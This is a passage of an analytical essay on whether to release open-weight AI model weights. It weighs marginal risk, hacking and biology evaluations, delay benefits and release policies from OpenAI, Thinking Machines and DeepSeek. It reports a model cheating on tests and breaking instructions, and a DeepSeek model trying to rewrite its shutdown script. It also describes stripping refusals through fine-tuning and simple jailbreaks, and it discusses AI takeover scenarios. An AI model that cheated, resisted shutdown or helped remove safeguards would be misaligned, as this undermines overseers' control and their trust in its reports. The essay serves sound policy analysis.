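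Nobody has yet shown that these gains continue in models as large as the best open-weight ones. If they do, filtering and suppression could stop people who have little skill and no suitable data. They would be much less useful against a determined group with some money, and once such a group published a restored version, anyone could download it. The MIT team needed its secret to last only until administrators had installed the patches, whereas a safeguard inside published weights has to last for as long as anyone keeps a copy, and its developer can't strengthen it when someone finds an easier way to remove it.

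## How much danger do released weights add, and what would withholding buy?

People can remove the safeguards from published weights, so the danger a release adds depends on what the unguarded model lets them do that they could not have done anyway. This marginal risk is the harm people would cause if a developer published the weights, minus the harm they would cause if it did not. Nobody can observe both outcomes, and the harm without a release is especially hard to estimate because attackers would still have search engines, textbooks, older open-weight models and closed models.

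### Compared with what?

In an invented example, 100 people attempt the same kind of attack with different kinds of help:

| Help available | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Web search only | 2 |
| The best open-weight model already published | 5 |
| The new open-weight model | 6 |
| A closed model with its safeguards switched off | 9 |

The new model adds four successful attacks compared with web search and one compared with existing open-weight models. Publishing it cannot have prevented any attack, even though it seems to remove three when compared with the closed model.

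The last comparison is flawed because outsiders cannot switch off a closed model's safeguards. Suppose only three people succeed with the closed model when its safeguards are on. Then the best help available to attackers before the release was the older open-weight model, and the release adds one attack. The existence of a better closed model therefore shows little about marginal risk unless attackers can get that model to help them.

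The added danger also depends on how skilled the attackers are. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted in June that researchers could already find many of the bugs that Anthropic's Mythos models find, without using those models. A new model may add little for people with that skill. It matters more to those who lack it, much as ready-made exploit code does in Shevlane and Dafoe's account.

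Older open-weight models are a fair baseline for judging a single release, since nobody can recall them. But when every developer uses this baseline, it hides the cumulative increase in risk. If each of ten releases raises the number of successful attacks by 10 percent, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but attacks end up 2.6 times as common (1.1 to the tenth power). Comparing each model with what people could do on a fixed earlier date would reveal the total increase, but would also blame the tenth developer for what the first nine had done, so an assessor needs both figures.

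### A hackathon without a comparison group

In 2023 Anjali Gopal, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues held a hackathon to find out whether open weights could help someone start a pandemic. Participants pretended they wanted to obtain and release a virus that had caused a past pandemic. They put openly malicious questions to Meta's Llama 2 and to a copy fine-tuned not to refuse. The ordinary version usually refused, but the altered one gave some participants nearly all the key information they needed to obtain the virus.

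The hackathon showed that fine-tuning got Llama 2 to help, but not that the help made anyone more dangerous, because no second group attempted the same task with only a search engine. This was critics' main objection, and it is a good one. A model of that period had learned most of its biology from public text, so a person with a search engine might have got just as far. Current models are far more capable than Llama 2, so the hackathon is now poor evidence for either side.

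### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI tried to make its open-weight model, gpt-oss, as dangerous as possible before publishing it. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls the method malicious fine-tuning. For biology, OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on capture-the-flag contests, in which a player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI wanted to measure how dangerous an attacker could make the model, which ordinary safety tests don't show because they test a model that still refuses harmful requests.

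Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of dangerous capability in both fields. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might "marginally increase biological capabilities" compared with other open-weight models, but did not substantially advance what such models could do. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

The comparison with o3 sets an upper limit on the danger, because if o3 could not do great harm, a weaker model could not either. This relies on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly. The comparison with open-weight models measures the increase in danger from the last release to this one, and small increases can add up over successive releases.

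OpenAI compared models with one another, so its results cannot show how much a novice would achieve with any of them. The hackathon tested people but included no comparison. OpenAI's result also reflects only what its researchers could get the model to do in the summer of 2025. Anyone with a copy can keep trying with newer methods and better data, although by 2026 an attacker would more likely start from a stronger model.

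### Government tests of hacking ability

In the first half of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of two open-weight models and described the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It gave them 70 short tasks, ranging from ones that suit a technically minded novice to ones that need an expert with ten years' experience. It also had them attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

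Z.ai's GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. In the simulated network it got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for open-weight models published between January and September 2025, so open models were catching up. Safeguards hardly slowed the testers down. When the other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, they asked again.

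Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far as the others, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so an attacker's costs might differ.

In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before the Chinese company Moonshot AI was due to publish the model's weights. They tested it on the same network and on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the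 target, which is the most serious result. The strongest closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

In the simulated network, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17, and the strongest American models between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems without human help, if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Real companies may be harder to attack, because the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had deliberately left a route through it.

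The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards for these tests. This is the right way to compare skill, but it does not show how useful each model is to an ordinary criminal. The best closed model is much better at hacking than Kimi K3 but may still be less useful to a criminal, because Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

There is less evidence about biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, evaluated GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind leading closed models in both biology and hacking. The model refused none of the biology tasks, which covered knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. That is worrying, but it does not show whether a novice could turn the answers into a weapon.

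### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had specifically trained it to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known flaws. That was higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It came third on ExploitBench, behind those two.

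*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai let only selected security partners use the model for two weeks of testing before it published the weights. Baptista and Chen of Reuters quoted Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Concordia had worked with Z.ai on its risk framework. Z.ai said publicly that it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and had trained it to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals came with the downloaded weights.

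*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) reported tests at Anthropic in which simple techniques got past those refusals between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits without human help. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) counts 50 successes in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and made available only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious people could do, but acknowledged that it could also help defenders.

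The number of exploits matters more than how often the refusals failed. Stricter refusals would have stopped only people unwilling to alter the model or download somebody else's altered copy. Such copies appeared quickly. On 4 September, *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (jyn, 2026) linked to a version of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash from which a group called DeAlignAI had already removed the refusals. Hardware to run it at home cost roughly $5,000 to $15,000. Much of the contrast with Claude therefore comes from the difference between open and closed models, and only part of it from Z.ai's carelessness.

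Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it benefits when people fear open ones. Its rivals in the argument have interests as well. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) names Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, as a leading advocate of more open American models, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Tests by people with less at stake are therefore more useful, and several of them support Anthropic's main finding:

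- CAISI had judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking on 17 September, as Fasano and colleagues mention.
- Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).
- Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, had it study fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reported that it produced working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The victim had only to click once.

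In June, Xiao and colleagues showed that Mythos Preview could build exploits from Firefox patches. Four months later, in Ament and colleagues' study, a model that anyone could download did similar work.

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes trials by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 carried out multi-stage attacks. In separate tests, the model broke its instructions and cheated. This is a reason for caution about test scores, because a model that cheats can score well without having the skill the test is supposed to measure. However, an attacker would not mind if the model reached its goal by a forbidden route.

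Between June and the end of August, open-weight models went from roughly the level of February's closed models to building exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview. Yet each release looked like a moderate or at least familiar improvement over the models just before it. Kimi K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 in the simulated network, and GLM-5.3 followed about a month later.

### Has anyone used open weights for a serious attack?

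Nathan Lambert, who had defended open models against earlier warnings, replied to Anthropic on 6 October. According to Blanco, Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the month or more since its release, and thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

This is a fair reply to anyone who expected immediate disaster, but a month is short, and misuse of an open-weight model is hard to detect. One of the best-documented cases of AI misuse involved a closed model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign, which it believed a Chinese state-sponsored group had run with the help of its coding tool, according to FT中文网's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI model tests limits of global cyber defences*. The case shows that keeping a model closed does not keep out determined attackers. However, because Anthropic ran the service, it could see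 what its customers were doing. Nobody could have watched the same group use a model on its own machines, so the absence of known cases is weaker evidence of safety for open models than for closed ones.

By the end of October Lambert was less confident. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described "Black October", a flood of newly disclosed critical flaws in widely used software, as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance then paused withdrawals because of a suspected theft of billions. Lambert warned against reading much into that, since cryptocurrency firms have long been targets of theft. He also took reports that emergency teams were overstretched as a sign that the system was working.

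A disclosed flaw is not an attack, and neither the disclosures nor the theft shows which model, if any, the people responsible used. The tests are much better evidence that open-weight models can help attackers than these events are that the models have done so.

### Four months behind, or seven?

Withholding a dangerous model achieves less the sooner an open-weight model catches up. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, puts the best open-weight models an average of four months behind the best closed ones in the first five months of 2026, compared with about three months in an October 2025 estimate. But in hacking, Lee and Barry (2026) put the open-weight model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in their October 2026 Epoch study, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

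Part of the difference arises because the four-month figure comes from Epoch's index of general ability, whereas Lee and Barry combined only tests of hacking. The lag varies by task. In September, Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind at working out how to assemble IKEA furniture. In hacking, open models also had further to catch up after April 2026, when AISI saw some of its largest jumps in ability from two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

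The choice of tests matters too, as the estimates for a single model, GLM-5.2, show:

- *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses general scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, puts it 3.4 months behind overall.
- CAISI (2026) found its general ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.
- CAISI also found it similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, which was four months older.
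- AISI put it four to seven months behind in hacking.

CAISI's figures therefore show a longer gap in general ability than in hacking, the reverse of the usual pattern. An estimate of the gap means little without the name of the test.

Public tests may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models trail by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train a model for a public test, either deliberately or by accident when its questions end up in the training data. This may be one reason GLM-5.3 beat the leading closed models on CyberGym in Z.ai's tests but came out half a year behind in Epoch's.

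All these estimates count from the closed model's release, but the capability may have existed earlier, as it did when Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography with unreleased models. The best open-weight models are also too large to run on an ordinary computer. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware took up to a year to match the best models. A criminal who can afford to rent chips therefore catches up sooner than a teenager with a gaming computer.

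The gap also changes, and weights are of little use without the computing power and tools to run them. In an essay that 4o4-ai summarises, Lambert criticised people who overlook these points. AISI's prices suggest, though, that computing power is becoming a smaller obstacle.

### How long a delay can one developer buy?

If a developer withholds the weights of a dangerous model and a rival publishes a model that is equally capable at the dangerous task two months later, withholding delays public access to that capability by two months, even if the first developer never releases its own weights. The rival's model can end the delay even if it is worse at everything else.

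When a developer has several rivals, withholding its weights delays release only until the first rival publishes. If three rivals would publish after two, five and nine months, the developer's restraint alone delays release by two months. Persuading the fastest rival to hold back as well would add three months, and persuading the next would add another four. An agreement among several companies is therefore worth much more than restraint by one, and the further ahead a developer is, the longer the delay it can achieve alone.

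The calculated delay could be longer if the rival depended on studying the first developer's weights, or zero if an equal model is already public. Spafford's objection that withholding the worm's code could only delay its spread applies here too, but the MIT team had shown that a delay can be useful if people use it to make repairs.

Delaying a release has two possible benefits. It prevents whatever extra harm people would have done with the weights in those months, and it gives defenders time to reduce the harm that follows. It also makes honest users wait just as long. If a model would cause as much harm in its first two months whenever it was published, withholding it only postpones the harm. How much a delay reduces later harm, rather than just postponing it, depends on how fast defenders can work.

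The July tests suggest that it was premature to consider this argument over by the summer, as some people did. GLM-5.2 was well behind the strongest closed models, and even Kimi K3 could not take over a browser. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), published in June, had interpreted a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the US, Britain and their closest allies as an admission that nobody could keep such capabilities from malicious people any longer. Withholding Mythos Preview kept bringing some benefit until GLM-5.3 came out at the end of August, between four and five months after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview.

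### Two months for software flaws

Defenders can do a lot to secure software in two months, provided they already know what to fix. Most of an organisation's Windows machines typically receive a patch within a week, but producing the patch takes longer. A two-month delay is shorter than the 90 days Google's Project Zero gives manufacturers to fix a flaw. Machines that nobody updates stay exposed however long the delay lasts.

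Another invented example shows how the value of a delay can grow. A company's systems contain 20 serious flaws, and its staff fix four a month. An attacker with the model has a 10 percent chance of finding each remaining flaw and needs only one.

| Weights become public after | Flaws left | Chance that the attacker finds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 20 | 88% |
| 2 months | 12 | 72% |
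| 4 months | 4 | 34% |
| 5 months | 0 | 0% |

The first two months of delay reduce the chance of a break-in by 16 percentage points, and the next two by more than twice as much. The early gain is smaller because fixing a few of a dozen flaws still leaves the attacker plenty to choose from. On these assumptions, a short delay can help much less than a slightly longer one.

In practice, new software brings new flaws, so the number never falls to zero. But attackers and defenders with similar models will tend to find the same flaws. If staff use such a model to find and fix the easiest ones first, an attacker's chance of finding each remaining flaw also falls, and the early months are worth more than the table suggests.

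Defenders can do this only if they have a comparable model during the delay. AISI describes the open-closed gap as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed systems. Anthropic tried to use that time through Project Glasswing, which gave trusted defenders Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues report that the participants found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Those flaws then had to be repaired, and in the FT中文网 article, someone close to a leading AI laboratory said it was easier to find and exploit flaws "than to patch everything in time". Anthropic's staff worried that companies would find more than they could deal with. If maintainers could repair 2,000 flaws a month, 10,000 would take them five months, about as long as the delay lasted. At that rate, a two-month delay would have left 6,000 unrepaired.

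Organisations outside such a programme benefit less from the delay. They receive the patches others write, but they cannot use a similar model to check their own private software until they can get one. When an open-weight model is released, they face the danger and gain the means to defend against it at the same time.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep advanced models from bad actors may divert money and political attention from improving weak computer systems. This need not happen, since a deadline can make people hurry. But if officials assume that withholding a model solves the problem and nobody uses the delay to repair those systems, withholding would do little more than postpone the danger.

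### Two months for biological threats

Biological defences take much longer. In January 2020, scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19, and the British government authorised the first fully tested vaccine eleven months later. That was exceptionally fast, and producing enough doses for the world took far longer. The developers also knew which virus they were fighting. Nobody can use a two-month delay to make a vaccine against a virus that an attacker has not yet chosen.

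The closest thing to a patch is screening by companies that make DNA to order. They can check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. In two months, a company could probably improve its software or start checking customers more carefully, but it could not make its competitors do the same. Better ventilation, stocks of protective equipment and faster vaccine production would help against many viruses, but they take years to put in place.

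If a model could really help a novice cause a pandemic, withholding its weights would mostly postpone the danger by two months, which is still worth something when the possible harm is so great. But public tests do not show that open-weight models have reached that point. OpenAI found at most a marginal increase from gpt-oss in 2025. SaferAI's results for GLM-5.2 measure how well and how willingly it answers questions, and an attacker would also need materials and laboratory skill.

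If a model did reach that point, defenders would need a delay of years. No developer could provide that on its own while open-weight models were only months behind.

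## Under what conditions is releasing model weights defensible?

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version because it feared misuse. It then released larger and larger versions until November. Since then, several developers have written rules for deciding whether to release a model, but researchers and companies still disagree about when the benefits of caution outweigh the drawbacks.

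### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on the text of about 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Given a sentence or two, the model could continue the text for several paragraphs in fairly fluent prose, which was new at the time. The company worried that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and fraudulent emails. OpenAI admitted it was not sure that withholding the model was right.

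The full model had 1.5 billion parameters. In February OpenAI published only a version with 124 million, and withheld the training data and training code. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

In the meantime, OpenAI worked with outside researchers, including a team at Cornell that asked people to rate the credibility of articles the models had written. The full model averaged 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07. Once the 774-million version was public in August, the full model therefore offered propagandists little more. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 percent of the full model's output, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far."

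By then, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, had trained their own copy of the full model with about $50,000 of computing and published it in August. OpenAI's restraint therefore delayed public access to a model of this kind by about six months, instead of the nine months in its own timetable.

GPT-2 seems to have been less dangerous than OpenAI feared, and withholding it for a few months did little harm. The staged release was useful mainly for collecting evidence, but OpenAI never found a reason to stop halfway. If it had, it could have withheld the full model but could not have recalled the smaller ones it had already released. OpenAI published no other large language model's weights until gpt-oss in 2025.

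### Who should control powerful models?

Nvidia, headed by Jensen Huang, and the other companies behind the July 2026 open letter want powerful models to be open. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander summarises one argument from their side, that criminals will get open-weight models whatever the law says, so honest people should have them for defence. This argument is persuasive only once an equally capable model is public, because until then delaying release can give defenders time to repair their systems.

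Elizabeth Seger, a researcher on AI governance, thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing the concentration of power. The MIT hackers had a similar reason for leaving passwords out of ITS. Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes open-weight models, argues that without strong open models, knowledge of how to train and run AI could end up in a few laboratories, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern it.

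*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes an event that supports this concern. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. A business that relied on downloaded weights would not have lost access in this way.

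The argument about power is strong, but it does not require developers to publish every model. Customers could have protected themselves against the June shutdown with a good open-weight model that contained no useful information about biological weapons. In 2023 Seger and several colleagues concluded that some future models might be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and looked for other ways to share control. Publishing weights also leaves much of the power with those who already had it. As Alexander notes, people with the weights can use a leading model, but they cannot build the next one without enormous computing resources.

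Dario Amodei of Anthropic supports publishing models that lack dangerous capabilities. Alexander found this position ambiguous, because the industry expected open-weight models to be dangerously good at hacking within a year and Amodei had not said what should happen then. The question became urgent in the same month as Alexander's essay, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3. Amodei's standard would presumably have excluded that model, but people who accept the standard can still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and who should decide.

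### A calculation about biological weapons

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research considered models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimated that releasing the weights of such models would kill about 100,000 more people a year on average than keeping them closed behind good safeguards, but he thought the benefits of release were probably larger.

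Greenblatt's estimate of deaths starts from COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thinks publication would raise the chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percent a year. At exactly 0.1 percent, this would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his figure of 100,000 a year must depend on a higher probability or on deadlier pandemics. He stresses that most of the danger comes from rare, very large disasters. He values each life at $1 million to $10 million, partly to cover the economic damage of pandemics, which puts the annual cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion. He doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of publication are that large.

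The benefit he has in mind is a lower risk of future AI systems taking control from humans. He puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30 percent, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20 percent of humanity. Open weights show the public what AI can do, and let researchers outside the big companies study how models work and how to make them safe.

These figures make Greenblatt's conclusion depend on a very small effect. Twenty percent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths, so open weights need only reduce the danger by one part in 16,000 to save 100,000 lives. They might easily do so, but they might just as easily increase the danger by that much, for example by helping more people to advance AI, a drawback Greenblatt acknowledges. Nobody can measure an effect this small, so the calculation does more to explain why he is reluctant to oppose publication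 than to show that publication is right.

One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If this is generally true, developers could publish small models, keep the largest closed, and preserve most of the benefit to research. Greenblatt replied that people did use models with 70 billion parameters and would increasingly use bigger ones. But he agreed that the benefit was quite uncertain and that it would be much smaller if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

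He does not campaign for publishing such models, and he calls it a "unilateral and aggressive action" for a company to do so unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly, has made the decision. But he advises people who worry mainly about takeover not to campaign against publication, because they would be opposing a popular cause that probably helps them. He would prefer that they press companies to keep their promises, test models properly and report the results honestly.

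Greenblatt also wants developers to remove virology from the training data, which he guesses might cut the risk to a half or a third. He wants them to lobby for better screening of DNA orders too, which he thinks could remove most of the risk from amateurs, though not from models that help with advanced weapons research.

He would change his view if models could make AI research progress about 1.5 times as fast, or could copy themselves and keep running without human help, because publication would then probably do more harm than good. Those capabilities looked further off when he wrote, soon after the release of Claude Opus 4. On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a speed limit on AI's role in improving itself (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*), so faster AI research is no longer a remote concern.

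### Waiting for the first small disaster

Alexander is neutral about open weights for now, although he doubts that they can last. He argues that governments refuse to prepare for threats and then react strongly once somebody gets hurt, so campaigners should demand action in advance only when acting after the first incident would be too late. He thinks AI takeover meets this condition, since a clever system would hide its intentions until it could win. He thinks hacking does not, because although criminals might do billions of dollars of damage, governments would ban open weights long before the internet collapsed.

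Alexander applies similar reasoning to biological attacks. He expects a small attack to cause a panic first, because AI will make terrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He takes comfort from a Wikipedia list of biological attacks by people outside governments, in which the median number of deaths is zero. But the median is a poor guide to this danger, because it would still be zero if 99 attacks killed nobody and the hundredth started a pandemic. Alexander himself recognises a different weakness, which is that attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there might be no small attack before a large one.

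A ban imposed after the first attack could stop later releases, but the attackers' copies would still work. This matters most for biological attacks, because defences against them take a long time to build.

Alexander expects closed models to stay about six months ahead of open ones, so people would have warning of what open models will soon be able to do. If the companies' AI systems are trustworthy, they could also help people prepare. There was such a warning for hacking, since Mythos Preview came months before GLM-5.3. But Alexander's own account of politics suggests that governments would waste much of any such warning period. The warning is most useful to people who can act without new laws, such as software maintainers and the developers themselves.

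### Thinking Machines' two questions

Mira Murati worked at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2 (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). In July 2026, Thinking Machines, the company she founded, published the weights of its first model, Inkling. It explained its approach later that month in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026).

Before a release, the company asks whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. Judging safety means finding out what harmful tasks the model can do, how easily people can use it and what happens when someone removes its safeguards. The world may not be ready until, for example, organisations have patched their systems and learned to detect attacks. A model that is too risky this year may be acceptable next year if defences have improved.

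At each step, the company wants to choose "the most open option the evidence supports". It describes several kinds of access short of publishing weights:

- Trusted defenders use the model early, on the company's servers, to find weaknesses and fix them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing did this.
- Vetted defenders fine-tune it there to build better tools for detecting and blocking attacks.
- Vetted safety researchers examine its inner workings.
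- The public uses it while the company watches for misuse.

A company can release a model in stages based on who has access and what they can do with it, with publishing the weights as an optional last stage. GPT-2's stages were based mainly on model size. Staging by access is better because the company can still withdraw access until it publishes the weights.

Letting users fine-tune a model on the developer's servers is an important compromise. Users can adapt the model using their own data and training methods, while the developer can monitor them and close their accounts. Thinking Machines says this captures most of the benefits of openness, though it carries more risk than only letting people query the model. Thinking Machines runs such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to favor this approach. This arrangement would not have helped Anthropic's customers in June, because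 a government can order a company to switch off its servers.

Thinking Machines compares giving defenders early access to a model with privately warning a software manufacturer before publishing a flaw. Both give defenders a head start, but publishing a flaw reveals only that flaw, while attackers can use a published model to look for more.

The company calls its framework incomplete. It has not yet decided what evidence justifies moving to the next stage, how to treat uncertainty, what should make it pause, or how to measure whether the world is ready. Two developers could therefore follow the framework faithfully and make opposite decisions about the same model.

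### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers of open-weight models, published a more definite policy on 3 December 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the 12-page summary requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for publishing its weights, so a model may be approved for online use but not for download.

DeepSeek first tests the model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control. For a planned open-weight release, it runs these tests without the online service's filters, as a downloader would use the model. ChinaTechNews reports that in a recent test, Concordia AI found a DeepSeek model trying to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of trials without such filters and 12 percent with them.

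The company then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones. It does this separately for each area, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains, so a model with an ordinary overall score can still land in the highest tier for hacking. The rules for publishing weights are these:

| Tier | Ability in a given area | Condition for publishing the weights |
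|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Analyse how close the risk comes to DeepSeek's red lines, reduce it, consider releasing in phases, and get the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Also show, in a written internal record, a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

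If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can postpone the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). A safety margin is a sensible requirement because released weights can't be recalled and outsiders will probably get more out of the model than its developer did.

However, a model's tier depends on what other companies have released. Suppose a test scores hacking ability from 0 to 100, and anything above 75 crosses a red line. The best open-weight model scores 60 and the best closed one 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 78 is in L2, and the analysis should stop its release. Then a careless rival publishes an open-weight model that scores 85. DeepSeek's model has not changed, but it now falls into L1 and needs only the standard assessment.

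Publishing the model at that point might add little danger, so the result is reasonable for a single decision. But if the whole industry follows such a rule, the least careful developer can lower the standard for everyone else. The standard assessment might still stop the model, and DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed scores. DeepSeek could remove the doubt by applying the red lines to every tier.

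The policy also distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do, as 刘 explains. A model that can deceive people may not tend to do so. This distinction matters for loss of control, but it is less reassuring about misuse, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model to deceive.

### Who checks the decision?

DeepSeek's ethics committee must approve the publication of any L2 or L3 model. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The company may invite outside experts when necessary. It also separates the people who test models from those who manage releases. These rules make it harder for one team to release a model on its own, but only DeepSeek employees are guaranteed a vote.

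Future releases must come with a public statement of the risks DeepSeek assessed and its reasons for publishing. But ChinaTechNews notes that the company has not promised to publish its full analyses of safety margins, the evidence that matters most for an L3 model. 刘 doubts that companies will always keep such voluntary promises when safety conflicts with profit.

OpenAI let METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, review the method OpenAI had used to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights, and OpenAI made that decision alone.

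In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, object to this arrangement. They argue that OpenAI judged gpt-oss against a moving target and without outside oversight. METR's review shows that outsiders did examine the method, but the criticism of the decision itself is sound. DeepSeek and Alibaba soon published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Özcan and colleagues point out that the public could only take the companies' word that these models were safe.

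CFG's *Beyond the binary*, published in February 2026, argues that openness should depend on "rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety", not on ideology or commercial pressure. It calls for shared, tiered standards, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers might eventually give the most sensitive weights only to verified users for approved purposes, much as some medical databases restrict access. They also want governments to strengthen defences, for example by screening DNA orders more rigorously.

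Giving weights only to verified users would suit hospitals and university laboratories better than hobbyists with no institution behind them. It also resembles the informal sharing of the Morris worm's code in 1988, when access depended on knowing the right people. Publishing the criteria for access would make it fairer. But each verified user would hold a complete copy, and a single leak would make the weights public, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model.

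### What the law can reach

The EU's AI Act sets some conditions on release. It excuses developers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation, but not if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of such models must test them against attack, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. They do not need official permission to publish. The European Commission can require a developer to withdraw a model afterwards, but this does not remove copies on other people's computers.

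Export controls have the same weakness. The June 2026 directive worked because Anthropic still controlled the servers that ran its models. Khawam points out that once a developer has published the weights, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious one, since large models need many of them and customs officers can stop a shipment.

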